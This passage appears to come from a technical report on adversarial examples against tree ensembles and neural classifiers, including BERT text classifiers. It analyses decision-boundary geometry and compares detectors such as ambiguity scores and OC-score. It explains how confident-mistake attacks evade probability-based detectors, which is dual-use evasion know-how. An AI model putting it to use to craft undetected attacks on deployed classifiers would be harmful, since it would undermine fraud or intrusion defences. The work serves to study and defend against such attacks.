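For the clothing images, too, a larger distance came with little change in confidence. The restricted search could use fewer features, so its average distance was 0.071 instead of 0.031, but confidence in the wrong class differed by only 0.018 on average.

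The differences also put a lower limit on some of the confidences. Both searches return misclassified inputs, so the confidence in the wrong class is at least 0.5 for each. On roadsafety, where the two confidences differ by 0.129 on average, the more confident example of each pair must average at least 0.63, and on the digits it must average at least 0.61. Distance-minimising attacks therefore produce confidences noticeably above 0.5 on data sets other than phoneme. Images also do not always behave like the few that Devos and colleagues printed, although the restricted search finds only the closest example that its smaller set of features allows.

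Cascioli and colleagues define the difference as the full search's result minus the restricted one's, without taking the absolute value. If they averaged these signed differences, positive and negative values could have cancelled, making the small averages smaller than they should be. The lower limits would still hold, because cancelling can only reduce the size of an average.

For random forests, the two searches differed by 0.016 to 0.053 under distance minimisation, which is roughly what one or two trees can contribute. These forests had only 25 trees because the exact attack was too slow on larger ones, so a single tree could change the average by up to 0.04.

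When Veritas maximises the wrong output, the full search covers every example available to the restricted search, so it should normally reach a higher confidence. For the clothing images, where the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of its range, this implies an average confidence of at least 0.82 for XGBoost and at least 0.88 for random forests, the latter based on a difference of 0.376.

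## Close to the boundary in distance, far from 0.5 in probability

The attacks that made XGBoost almost certain of wrong answers could change each feature by up to five times the median minimum distance to the decision boundary. For most tree ensembles this distance is very small, so normal inputs also lie close to the boundary, even though the model gives most of them a probability far from 0.5.

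### How close normal inputs are

For each model in their 2022 experiments, Devos and colleagues report the median distance from correctly classified inputs to their closest adversarial examples, which is also the median distance to the boundary. Every feature is scaled from 0 to 1.

| Data set | XGBoost | Random forest | GROOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| webspam | 0.0014 | 0.0041 | 0.083 |
| spambase | 0.0021 | 0.0026 | 0.05 |
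| higgs | 0.0051 | 0.012 | 0.16 |
| covtype | 0.014 | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST (pullover or coat) | 0.016 | 0.04 | 0.018 |
| ijcnn1 | 0.017 | 0.036 | 0.32 |
| phoneme | 0.032 | 0.056 | 0.11 |
| MNIST (2 or 4) | 0.032 | 0.0098 | 0.4 |

On the bank's scale, 0.0014 is 140 in income or about 20 days of seniority. Changes of at most that size can flip XGBoost's prediction for half of the webspam inputs it gets right, although the attacker may need to change many of the 254 features at once. On the clothing images, 0.016 is about four of the 255 steps between black and white.

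XGBoost is usually the easiest to fool and GROOT forests the hardest, as in the few images that Devos and colleagues printed. They don't explain the two exceptions. On the digits, the random forest's median distance is less than a third of XGBoost's. On the clothing images, they set GROOT to withstand changes of 0.4, but its median distance is only 0.018.

Distances this small are of little use to a detector. An input's distance from the training data hardly helps when the adversarial example is within 0.0014 of a normal input, and anomaly detectors that use only the features mostly did poorly in the same experiments. Distance to the boundary could in principle identify an adversarial example that has only just crossed it, but an attacker who goes a little further can end up as far beyond the boundary as the original was in front of it.

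### How steeply the probability changes

Suppose a typical phoneme input has the mean confidence of 0.99 and is XGBoost's median distance from the boundary, 0.032 of a feature's range. Confidence then has to fall by 0.49 over that distance, a rate of about 15 per unit of distance (about 9 with the random forest's median). Since p can't change by more than 1 in total without turning back, it can be this steep only over a short distance and must be nearly flat on either side.

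In a linear model, confidence can return soon after an input crosses the boundary. Let the score be z = w·x + b, where w lists the weights of the features, and let p = σ(z) as before. Along the shortest route to the boundary, the score falls at a constant rate. An input with a score of 4.6 has a p of 0.99. If its distance from the boundary is r, the score reaches 0 at r and −4.6 at 2r. The model's confidence in the wrong class is 0.61 at 1.1r, 0.91 at 1.5r and 0.99 at 2r. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, call the point at 2r the mirror image of the original.

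If the original's score were 10 instead, p would be between 0.1 and 0.9 for only 22% of the route from the original to its mirror image. So the more confident a linear model is about normal inputs at a given distance from the boundary, the smaller the part of that route where its probabilities are ambiguous.

A tree ensemble's score changes in steps and need not be symmetric around the boundary, so doubling the distance won't always reproduce the original confidence. Still, at twice the median distance on webspam, an attack on XGBoost would change each feature by at most 0.0028.

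### Close in one direction, far in most others

Ordinary measurement noise generally doesn't flip predictions, even when the boundary is this close, because only a few directions lead to it quickly. For the linear model, we can calculate how much farther away the boundary is in a random direction. Suppose an input has d features and lies at an l2 distance r from the boundary, and w is scaled to have length 1.

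1. The shortest route runs parallel to w and has length r.
2. A step of length t in the direction of another unit vector u changes the score by t(w·u). Reaching the boundary takes a step of r/|w·u| if u leads towards it. If u leads away, no step is long enough.
3. The squares of u's components along any d perpendicular directions add up to 1. A random u favours none of these directions, so the average of (w·u)² is 1/d.
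4. The typical size of w·u is therefore 1/√d, and the step has to be about √d times as long as r.

√d is 28 for a digit image with 784 pixels and 2.2 for phoneme's five features. Half of all random directions lead away from the boundary. Among the rest, the median step to the boundary in high dimensions is closer to 1.5√d times r.

The l∞ norm gives a similar result. An attacker who can change every feature by ε can shift the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Random noise between −ε and ε partly cancels out across features. If all features have equal weight, the attacker's shift is √(3d) times the typical shift from noise, or 15 times for 75 features. If only one feature has a nonzero weight, the factor is 1.7, however many other features there are.

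Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, 2026) made this comparison on models that detect malicious network traffic. They tested XGBoost and two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, which are pretrained networks that receive labelled rows with each query instead of being retrained for the task. For each model, they optimised perturbations against a small neural network that imitated it, then tried them on the model itself. The control was random noise with the same maximum change per feature. They measured these changes in units of standard deviation, so their limits aren't comparable with the distances in the table above.

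On N-BaIoT, a botnet data set with 114 features after screening, optimised changes of up to 0.5 standard deviations altered XGBoost's prediction for 65% of the rows it had classified correctly, compared with 26% for noise of the same size. The difference was largest, at 52 percentage points, when the limit was 0.1 standard deviations.

Direction doesn't always matter this much. On CIC-IDS2017, the other traffic data set, the optimised changes fooled TabICL more often than noise did by 35 points at a limit of 0.05, but at 0.5 noise came within one point of them. On N-BaIoT the pattern for TabICL was reversed, with almost no difference at 0.05 and a 51-point advantage for the optimised changes at 0.5. Since the optimised changes came from an imitation of each model, they may have missed the best direction, and the true advantage of choosing a direction could be larger.

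Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) accidentally ran something close to a noise test in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*. They used an attack called ZOO, which estimates the slope of the model's output by nudging each feature slightly. XGBoost's output is flat inside each of its boxes, so the estimates are close to zero and the attack moves in an essentially random direction. On phishing data, XGBoost's accuracy was 0.981 without an attack. Averaged over limits of up to 0.3 standard deviations, it was 0.980 under ZOO and 0.362 under Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps the ones that help. These are single runs on 300 inputs, and the two attacks made different numbers of queries, but the difference is very large.

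The same effect appears in the leaves that inputs reach. Devos and colleagues compared adversarial changes with random ones that altered the same number of features and had the same l∞ size. The adversarial changes moved inputs to new leaves in many more trees. The difference was smaller on data sets with few features, such as phoneme, where a random change is more likely to hit a feature that many trees use.

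In *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, He, Li and Song (2018) started from an image and moved outwards in random perpendicular directions until the neural network's prediction changed. They used 784 directions for handwritten digits, searching both ways along each, and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. For adversarial examples from a distance-minimising attack, a small step in nearly every direction changed the prediction back to the original class, whereas the boundary around normal images was usually farther away.

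A flat boundary would not produce that result. If one direction leads back across a flat boundary, the opposite direction leads away from it, so at most half of the directions could return to the original class. The misclassified region around these examples must therefore be narrow or strongly curved, at least in the images that He and colleagues plotted. Some detectors exploit this by adding random noise to inputs. But when an attack was designed to make the model misclassify slightly shifted copies of the image too, the boundary was further away in random directions. On the digits, no single cut-off on the minimum or median distance separated these examples well from normal images.

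### Why boundaries pass so close to the data

An early explanation from Goodfellow and colleagues was that tiny changes add up when there are many features. Tanay and Griffin objected in 2016 that the score also grows with the number of features, so the relative effect stays the same. They enlarged images of handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each version. The changes needed to make each classifier mislabel 99% of its test images looked equally strong at both sizes. Having many features can therefore explain why changes in a chosen direction are so much more effective than changes in a random one, but it doesn't by itself put the boundary close to the data.

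Their explanation is that the boundary tilts. Real data vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Tilting the boundary along a direction in which the data barely vary has almost no effect on which side each input falls, but it brings the boundary much closer to all of them. In one of their examples, the variance is 1 in the useful direction and one millionth in the other. Tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes the classification of only 0.2% of inputs but shrinks the distance to the boundary by a factor of about six. If training keeps the scores of normal inputs as high as before, the score must change about six times as steeply, so an input can be very close to the boundary and still have a probability far from 0.5.

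Tanay and Griffin attribute the strongest tilting to overfitting. With strong regularisation, a penalty that discourages a model from fitting every detail of its training data, the boundary of their classifier of 3s and 7s was almost parallel to the one halfway between the two class averages. With weak regularisation, the two boundaries were almost at right angles, and the classifier's test error was higher than at an intermediate setting. This is good evidence for linear classifiers, but they did not test deep networks for the same effect.

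In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) argue that a small error rate is enough to produce adversarial examples, without tilting or overfitting. They trained neural networks to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. One network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points, yet a search confined to the inner sphere found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18 from random points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

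"Adversarial Spheres" proves that for any model with accuracy a on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest mistake is at most about Φ⁻¹(a)/√d, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and d is the number of dimensions. At 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, this limit is 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in ten million raises it only to 0.23. The limit is small because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to any given equator. Even if all the mistakes are packed into a single cap around a pole, the cap's edge is close to most of the sphere.

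Mistakes are not inevitable in this problem, since a simpler network suited to spheres learned a perfect boundary from 50 million points. But when Gilmer and colleagues started such a network with a perfect boundary and trained it for 1,000 steps to reduce its average loss, an attack could find mistakes. The network had begun with probabilities of 0.0016 and 0.9994 for the two spheres, so it had little to gain from more training except higher confidence.

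The theorem applies only to spheres, and the results for the tree ensembles suggest that the error rate matters less elsewhere. On webspam, XGBoost classified 99% of test inputs correctly and GROOT only 80%, but GROOT's median distance was about 60 times XGBoost's.

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) places adversarial examples just outside the data, whereas Gilmer and colleagues found mistakes among the data. In this model, natural images lie near a surface (a manifold) with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. During training, the network's decision boundary first moves close to this surface and then forms shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. An adversarial perturbation moves an image off the surface at nearly a right angle. The image crosses the boundary after a tiny distance,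 and moving it about as far again is enough for the network to assign the wrong class with high confidence.

To test this, Shamir and colleagues compared attacks that had to stay on an approximation of the surface with attacks that had to leave it at a right angle. The average l2 distance was 1.87 for on-surface attacks and 0.305 for perpendicular ones on CIFAR-10, and 0.849 and 0.152 on ImageNet. This gap is weaker evidence than it appears, because a random direction is also nearly perpendicular to a surface with few dimensions. With n pixels and a k-dimensional surface, a random vector is about √(n/k) times as long as its component along the surface. For CIFAR-10 that ratio is 4.9 for a random vector, compared with 5.6 for the adversarial perturbations. The corresponding ratios are 6.5 and 5.5 for ImageNet, and 7 and 3.7 for handwritten digits. The perturbations were hardly more perpendicular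 than random vectors on natural images, and clearly less so on digits.

The difference in distances adds little to this. If the score is roughly linear near an image, staying on the surface should lengthen the shortest route by the same ratio. The measured factors were 3.6 for digits, 6.2 for CIFAR-10 and 5.7 for ImageNet, close to the adversarial ratios of 3.7, 5.6 and 5.5. Artificial curved surfaces provide better evidence, because the ratios there were 33 and 18 against an expected 4.9.

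The accounts also differ on what should happen during training. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, estimated the distance from 1,000 training and 1,000 test images to the boundary after every pass through the training data. They used an attack that stops at the first changed prediction, so their estimates are somewhat too high. Before training, the boundary was very close to the images. It jumped away during the first pass, then moved steadily closer, including late in training. The pattern held for two kinds of network on digits, clothing images and CIFAR-10.

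Overfitting doesn't explain well why the boundary moves closer to images during training. The boundary moved closer while test error was still falling, and it was no closer to training images than to test images. The dimpled-manifold model fits only partly. Shamir and colleagues saw the boundary move closer early in training and then stay at about the same distance, but they followed only 100 CIFAR-10 images, and Mickisch and colleagues saw it keep moving closer. Limited model capacity doesn't explain the movement either. When Mickisch and colleagues trained the same networks on adversarial examples, the boundary stayed much further from the images, as it usually does for GROOT forests.

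They also found that natural images a network misclassifies are, on average, significantly closer to the boundary than those it classifies correctly, and that training moves the boundary even closer to the misclassified images.

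## How well ambiguity detects adversarial examples in tree ensembles

A detector based on the predicted probability can work even when normal inputs lie very close to the decision boundary, as long as their probabilities are far from 0.5 and those of adversarial examples are near it. In tree ensembles, attacks that minimise distance usually produce adversarial examples with probabilities near 0.5, but attacks that maximise the wrong output usually don't. How well the ambiguity score performs therefore depends heavily on which attacks a test includes.

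### Running the detector

The model already computes p, so the detector only has to convert it to an ambiguity score and flag the input if the score is above a threshold. The operator can set this threshold without having seen an attack. For example, if the bank wants to keep deciding 95% of normal applications automatically, it can set the threshold at the score that only 5% of a set of past applications exceed. The model shouldn't have trained on these applications, because models tend to be more confident about their training data.

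Ambiguity-based detection doesn't require training a second model, and the calculation takes almost no time. In their 2023 tests, Devos and colleagues measured less than 0.01 milliseconds per input on every data set. The 2022 preprint gives averages of 0.016 to 0.042 milliseconds, but the standard deviations are larger than the averages, so a few slow measurements may account for much of the difference.

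Both studies compare ambiguity with the same four rivals:

- OC-score, Devos and colleagues' own method, counts the trees in which an input reaches a different leaf from the most similar training example of the predicted class.
- The local outlier factor (LOF) is a general anomaly detector that measures how isolated an input is compared with its neighbours.
- An isolation forest, another anomaly detector, measures how quickly random splits separate an input from the rest of the data.
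- ML-LOO, a method from the neural-network literature, sets each feature to zero in turn and measures how much the resulting changes in p vary.

Some of these take much longer to compute than ambiguity. Building the LOF model for covtype took 55 minutes in the 2022 experiments, and in 2023 the researchers trained LOF on at most 20,000 examples to avoid such delays.

### Results by attack confidence

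The 2023 study groups its four attacks by the confidence they produce, with LT-attack and exact distance minimisation in the low-confidence group and Veritas and Cube in the high-confidence group. These are the average AUCs, with the spreads that Devos and colleagues report.

| Detector | XGBoost, low | Random forest, low | GROOT, low | XGBoost, high | Random forest, high | GROOT, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
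| Ambiguity | 0.98 ± 0.02 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.98 ± 0.03 | 0.63 ± 0.21 | 0.76 ± 0.15 | 0.70 ± 0.16 |
| OC-score | 0.94 ± 0.05 | 0.98 ± 0.02 | 0.93 ± 0.10 | 0.97 ± 0.03 | 0.95 ± 0.05 | 0.93 ± 0.07 |
| LOF | 0.52 ± 0.04 | 0.57 ± 0.08 | 0.70 ± 0.12 | 0.69 ± 0.18 | 0.78 ± 0.18 | 0.90 ± 0.10 |
| Isolation forest | 0.53 ± 0.02 | 0.52 ± 0.05 | 0.64 ± 0.10 | 0.60 ± 0.11 | 0.63 ± 0.15 | 0.77 ± 0.13 |
| ML-LOO | 0.80 ± 0.19 | 0.54 ± 0.18 | 0.52 ± 0.26 | 0.58 ± 0.21 | 0.45 ± 0.25 | 0.43 ± 0.26 |

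Ambiguity, the simplest detector, is also the best on low-confidence examples, with higher averages and smaller spreads than OC-score for all three kinds of ensemble. On high-confidence examples, it does worse than even LOF, which doesn't use the model. The gap is largest for GROOT, where ambiguity scores 0.70 and LOF scores 0.90. Fooling a GROOT forest usually takes a larger change to the input, which makes some of the altered inputs unusual enough for an ordinary anomaly detector to flag.

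The AUC also sets a minimum detection rate at a given coverage. Suppose a detector flags a share f of normal inputs and misses a share m of adversarial ones. Every missed adversarial input scores no higher than any flagged normal input, so apart from ties the AUC is at most 1 − m × f. With an AUC of 0.98 and 90% coverage (f = 10%), m is at most 20%, so ambiguity catches at least 80% of XGBoost's low-confidence adversarial examples on average.

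For high-confidence adversarial examples, the AUC of 0.63 sets an upper limit on the detection rate. Every detected adversarial input ranks as more ambiguous than every normal input that passes, so the AUC is at least the detection rate times the coverage (the share of normal inputs that pass). At 90% coverage, the average detection rate can therefore be no more than 70%, and it may be far lower.

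Ambiguity detects high-confidence attacks on random forests somewhat better than those on XGBoost, probably because a forest gives an extreme probability only when nearly all of its trees agree. An attack may change enough trees' predictions to produce a confident wrong answer but still leave more disagreement among the trees than many normal inputs do. AUC depends on the order of the scores, so a small but consistent difference is enough to raise it.

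### Differences between data sets

XGBoost's high-confidence average of 0.63 has a large spread, 0.21. Devos and colleagues also report the AUC on each data set for all four attacks combined. Ambiguity with XGBoost had an AUC of 0.96 on webspam, 0.88 on the digits and 0.82 on higgs. On the other five data sets, its AUC was between 0.74 and 0.78, with the lowest on Fashion-MNIST.

Each attack supplied the same number of examples, so the overall AUC is the average of the low-confidence and high-confidence AUCs. This allows a rough estimate of how well ambiguity detected high-confidence attacks on each data set. On webspam, the overall AUC was 0.96, so the high-confidence AUC must have been at least 0.92, even if the low-confidence AUC was a perfect 1. On Fashion-MNIST, if the low-confidence AUC was near its usual 0.98, the high-confidence AUC was about 0.50, no better than guessing. The same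 calculation gives 0.52 to 0.58 for the other four data sets in the weaker group.

The average of 0.63 doesn't describe a typical data set well, because webspam and the digits pulled it up. On most data sets, ambiguity was close to useless against confident attacks. Webspam also shows that an attack designed to maximise the wrong output doesn't always move the ensemble's probability far enough from 0.5 to resemble that of a normal input.

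These estimates vary across data sets by about 0.15, less than the reported spread of 0.21, so Veritas and Cube examples from the same data set probably got different AUCs. Where the two AUCs averaged about 0.50, one would then have been below 0.5.

### Larger perturbations

In the 2022 experiments, ambiguity detected the closest adversarial examples well on all eight data sets and for every kind of ensemble attacked. Its AUC generally fell when Devos and colleagues allowed changes of up to two or five times the median minimum distance.

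They note two exceptions, ijcnn1 and the digits, where ambiguity still detected most adversarial examples aimed at random forests and GROOT. The later study had similar results. On ijcnn1, ambiguity's AUC across all four attacks was 0.97 for random forests and 0.99 for GROOT, compared with 0.75 for XGBoost.

Devos and colleagues don't explain the exceptions, but class imbalance may explain ijcnn1. About 90% of its examples belong to one class, so always predicting that class would give 90% accuracy. In the 2022 experiments, GROOT's accuracy was 91% and the random forest's was 93%, which suggests that neither often gave the rare class a high probability. Most attacks start from an example of the common class and have to make the model predict the rare one. If the model seldom gives the rare class a high probability anywhere in the input space, these attacks can't find a confident mistake.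 XGBoost's accuracy was 99%, so it must have learned to distinguish the rare class, and an attack could find inputs that it wrongly assigned to that class with high probability.

For the digits, the distance limits on the attack may matter more. The random forest's median distance was so small that five times that distance was only 0.05 of the pixel range, which may be too little to change most of the trees' predictions. For GROOT, Veritas often found the same image at both of the larger limits, so the extra distance made little difference.

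The anomaly detectors showed the opposite trend on some data sets. LOF and isolation forests were usually poor, but they improved on phoneme, covtype and ijcnn1 at the fivefold limit, where adversarial examples began to fall well outside the training data. For both XGBoost and random forests, these three had the largest median distances of the six tabular data sets, so five times the median took the attacker further from the data. This fits the results better than the number of features does. Devos and colleagues say these three data sets have the fewest features, but covtype has 54 and higgs has 33.

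### How an AUC can fall below 0.5

On the phoneme dataset, larger perturbations pushed ambiguity's AUC below 0.5 because they made the model even more confident than it was about normal inputs. Suppose, for example, that three normal inputs have ambiguities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, and three adversarial ones have 0.004, 0.008 and 0.03. The adversarial input has the higher ambiguity in only two of the nine possible pairs (0.03 against 0.01 and 0.02), so the AUC is 2/9, or about 0.22. If a distance-minimising attack on the same model had produced adversarial ambiguities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the adversarial input would have the higher ambiguity in all nine pairs with the same normal inputs, and the AUC would be 1.0.

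An AUC of 0.22 is still informative, because flagging the least ambiguous inputs instead would turn it into 0.78. But the operator would have to know which attack to expect, because the reversed detector would rank every distance-minimising example below every normal input. If both kinds of attack occur equally often, the AUC is 11/18, or 0.61, for the usual ranking and 0.39 for the reversed one.

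A detector could also withhold predictions when ambiguity is either very high or very low. In this small example, flagging inputs with ambiguity below 0.009 or above 0.1 catches five of the six adversarial inputs with no false alarms. But a real XGBoost model is very confident about most normal inputs, so a rule against extreme certainty would probably withhold a large share of its ordinary predictions.

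ML-LOO had the most extreme reversal in the 2023 tests. Its premise is that setting features to zero changes p by more varied amounts for adversarial examples than for normal ones. With GROOT on ijcnn1, its AUC was 0.04, so the opposite was almost always true. Reversing the ranking would have raised that AUC to 0.96, but it would also have lowered the AUC with GROOT on the digits from 0.86 to 0.14.

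### Accuracy at different confidence levels

An AUC summarises a whole ranking in one number, so it doesn't show where a detector makes mistakes. Devos and colleagues therefore sorted all the normal and adversarial test inputs for XGBoost by the model's confidence, moved a fixed-size window from the lowest confidence to the highest, and measured each detector's accuracy inside it.

Measuring accuracy requires a yes-or-no decision on each input, so each detector flagged the inputs that scored above its own median across the whole test. The median is a fair threshold for comparing detectors because half of the test inputs were adversarial. Each detector's threshold stayed the same in every window.

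Ambiguity was the most accurate of the five detectors in the windows with the lowest confidence, but its accuracy dropped sharply toward the middle of the ranking and recovered only slightly after that. OC-score stayed accurate across the full range. LOF did poorly at low confidence but sometimes improved at the very top, where a small fraction of the adversarial examples were outliers.

In this test, sorting inputs by confidence is the same as sorting them by ambiguity in reverse, so the ambiguity detector flags every input in the lower half of the ranking and none in the upper half. Its accuracy is therefore the share of adversarial inputs in a lower window and the share of normal inputs in an upper one.

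An idealised version of one round has 2,000 normal inputs, 1,000 low-confidence adversarial examples and 1,000 high-confidence ones. In this version, the low-confidence examples all rank below everything else, and the high-confidence ones are mixed evenly among the normal inputs.

| Part of the ranking | Normal inputs | Adversarial inputs | Detector's decision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least confident quarter | 0 | 1,000 | Flag | 100% |
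| Second quarter | 667 | 333 | Flag | 33% |
| Most confident half | 1,333 | 667 | Pass | 67% |

The low-confidence attacks all fall in the first quarter, but the detector flags every input up to the median, so the inputs it flags after the first quarter are mostly normal. In the tests, Devos and colleagues attribute the drop near the middle to windows with roughly equal numbers of normal and adversarial inputs, which would put the accuracy there at about 50%.

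Using the median as the threshold makes the drop look somewhat worse than necessary. In the idealised round, the detector classifies about 67% of all inputs correctly. Flagging only the least confident quarter would avoid 667 false alarms and raise that figure to about 75%. The detector would still miss all 1,000 high-confidence adversarial examples, and no other threshold on ambiguity could separate them from normal inputs with similar ambiguity.

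The idealised detector has an AUC of 1.0 on the low-confidence half of the adversarial examples and 0.5 on the other half, which averages to 0.75. This is very close to the 0.74 to 0.78 that ambiguity achieved with XGBoost on five of the eight data sets. A detector can therefore have an overall AUC of about 0.75 without being moderately good at detecting every attack.

### How the mix of attacks changes the average

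Each adversarial example in a test faces the same normal inputs, so the overall AUC is a weighted average. If a share s of the adversarial examples comes from low-confidence attacks, then

AUC = s × AUC(low) + (1 − s) × AUC(high).

With the 2023 averages for XGBoost, different values of s give these results.

| Share of low-confidence attacks | Ambiguity | OC-score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.63 | 0.97 |
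| 25% | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| 75% | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 100% | 0.98 | 0.94 |

The 50% row matches the actual test, which used two attacks of each kind. If the test had used only LT-attack and exact minimisation, ambiguity would have ranked first among the five detectors for every kind of ensemble. With only Veritas and Cube, it would have ranked third for XGBoost and random forests and fourth for GROOT.

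Ambiguity outperforms OC-score once low-confidence attacks make up roughly 90% of the total for XGBoost, 95% for random forests and 80% for GROOT. These figures are approximate because they come from rounded averages and the two detectors perform similarly near the crossover. Even so, a modest share of confident attacks is enough to cancel ambiguity's advantage.

The AUC depends on which adversarial examples a test includes, not on the proportion of normal inputs. The 2022 tests usually had 500 adversarial examples among 2,500 normal ones, and the 2023 tests had equal numbers, but a detector that ranks inputs equally well in both will get the same AUC.

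The 2022 preprint also plots detection rate against coverage, averaged over its three sets of adversarial examples. OC-score detected more at each level of coverage in nearly all cases. But only one of the three sets contains closest adversarial examples, so this average also gives more weight to attacks that can go past the boundary.

Unlike a test designer, an operator can't choose what share of attacks are low-confidence. An attacker who knows that the bank holds back ambiguous applications has a reason to avoid low-confidence attacks, so that share may change once the detector is in use. Devos and colleagues call low-confidence attacks the weaker kind because XGBoost is so confident about normal inputs that these attacks are easy to spot.

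### Tests on network traffic

All the AUCs above come from the group that developed OC-score. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani's *Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* tests OC-score on four data sets of network and vehicle traffic and reports AUCs of 0.50, 0.99, 1.00 and 0.38. The 0.50 and 0.38 look like serious failures, but they probably don't measure the same thing.

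Their comparison also gives AUCs for GROOT, which classifies traffic as an attack or benign and has no separate output for flagging adversarial inputs, so the AUCs seem to measure the final classification of the traffic. The error rates also suggest this. Half of the test inputs were adversarial, so a detector's accuracy should equal the average of its true positive and true negative rates. On the first data set, these rates are 1.00 and 0.33 for OC-score, which average 0.67, but the accuracy is 0.50. That would fit if the "positives" were network attacks and made up about a quarter of the inputs. The low AUCs may still reflect a problem with OC-score on these data sets, but they aren't comparable with the values from Devos and colleagues.

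In their later work on car networks, Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani report an AUC of 1.000 for OC-score on two data sets. OC-score averaged 6.3 milliseconds per input on one and 31.5 on the other because it searches a large set of training examples. A fast car network can deliver a message every 0.112 milliseconds, so they replaced the search with a neural network that needs less than 0.08 milliseconds. Ambiguity would probably be fast enough too, but neither study tested how well it detects attacks on this kind of data.

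## Confident adversarial examples in text and image neural networks

On most data sets, the ambiguity score did little better than guessing against attacks that push a tree ensemble towards a confident mistake. Neural networks could differ, because their outputs change continuously, whereas a tree ensemble's jump. But an attack that isn't minimising distance can continue past the decision boundary, and its result then depends on how confident the network becomes there.

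The usual detector for a network flags inputs with a low maximum softmax probability. With two classes, this is the same as flagging inputs with high ambiguity.

### Text attacks that stop when the label changes

Text attacks replace words or introduce misspellings. *ADDMU*, by Yin and colleagues, defines an adversarial text as one that changes the network's prediction and satisfies constraints on grammar or meaning. The TextFooler attack, for example, checks that a replacement word is the same part of speech as the original and that a separate language model rates the two sentences as similar. The usual attacks stop at the first altered text that meets all these conditions.

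In one of the paper's examples, the network predicted the original topic of a news item about a video game awards show with a probability of 0.93. When "Video Game Awards" was changed to "tv Game Awards", it predicted a wrong topic with a probability of 0.57. When the phrase was changed to "Video play Awards" instead, it predicted a wrong topic with a probability of 0.90. Replacing a single word can therefore cause a wrong prediction with either a probability near 0.5 or a much higher one.

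Detectors mostly catch attacked texts whose two largest class probabilities are close together. Yin and colleagues found this even with RDE, a leading detector that doesn't use those probabilities but estimates how dense the training texts are around an input in the network's internal feature space. When the attacks stopped as soon as the predicted label changed, RDE also did worse in most tests than the maximum softmax probability, a far simpler measure. Yin and colleagues suggest that RDE and similar detectors only approximate the softmax probabilities, which would explain both results.

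### Requiring a confident wrong answer

To remove this shortcut, Yin and colleagues made the attacks continue until the wrong class reached a set probability. They call the results "far-boundary" examples. The threshold was 0.9 for SST-2 (sentences from film reviews), Yelp (longer customer reviews) and AGNews (news items on four topics), and 0.7 for SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They chose these thresholds so that the network's average confidence would be about the same on attacked and natural texts.

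Confident mistakes were often nearly as easy to find as low-confidence ones. Against BERT, a widely used language model, TextFooler succeeded on 95% of SST-2 texts whether or not the mistake had to be confident. On SNLI, requiring confidence lowered its success rate from 97% to 91%. The same requirement had a larger effect on an attack based on misspellings, lowering its success rate on SNLI from 74% to 51%.

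People rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well the altered texts kept their original meaning. The average fell only from 3.96 to 3.90 on SST-2 and from 4.11 to 4.08 on Yelp, with 50 examples from each of three attacks. Automated counts of grammatical errors also differed little.

The true class of some texts may have changed even when the average rating does not show it. In a separate check, Yin and colleagues asked people to label the sentiment of texts from the ordinary attacks. With an attack called BAE on SST-2, 60% of the texts their detector missed had changed sentiment, compared with 14% of those it caught. In one sentence about new movies, "a bright sheen" had become "a bad sheen". Since the detector caught 46% of the BAE texts, about 39% of all BAE texts on SST-2 had probably changed sentiment. A confident prediction of the new sentiment is correct for such a text, so the text isn't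 an adversarial example. The check did not cover far-boundary texts, some of which may also have changed sentiment.

The table shows how well the maximum softmax probability detected attacks on BERT, averaged over four attacks. The detection rates use a threshold that flags at most 10% of natural texts.

| Data set | Detection rate, ordinary | Detection rate, far-boundary | AUC, ordinary | AUC, far-boundary |
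|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 58.7% | 27.5% | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| AGNews | 90.6% | 72.9% | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Yelp | 69.5% | 64.2% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| SNLI | 46.8% | 22.5% | 0.78 | 0.71 |

Requiring the network to make a confident mistake cut the detection rate by more than half on SST-2 and SNLI but made little difference on Yelp. The AUC stayed well above 0.5 in every case, even though the network classified these texts confidently.

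Every far-boundary text on SST-2, AGNews and Yelp has a confidence of at least 0.9, but the detector flags some of them because 0.9 is not a high probability for these networks. Its cut-off must therefore be above 0.9. It flags at most 10% of natural texts, so at least 90% of those must also have a confidence above 0.9.

Matching the average confidence doesn't prevent this. Suppose that 90% of natural texts have a confidence of 0.99 and the other 10% have 0.59, while every attacked text has 0.95. Both averages are 0.95, but flagging every text with a confidence below 0.97 would still catch every attacked text with a false alarm rate of 10%, and the AUC would be 0.9.

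The far-boundary attacks also stop early, once the wrong class reaches a probability of 0.9, so many of their results may lie only slightly above that threshold. The three examples printed in the paper have probabilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.95. Requiring 0.99 might have reduced detection much more, but the experiments did not include this setting.

### Whether the detectors did worse than guessing

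Yin and colleagues describe existing detectors as "worse than random guess" on far-boundary examples. They base this on the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flagged texts that really are adversarial. With equal numbers of natural and adversarial texts, a detection rate t and a false alarm rate f give

F1 = 2t / (1 + t + f).

They treat an F1 of 50 (on a scale of 0 to 100) as random guessing. A rule that flags half of all texts at random would get this score, but their detectors were limited to flagging 10% of natural texts, so the right comparison is a rule that flags 10% of all texts at random.

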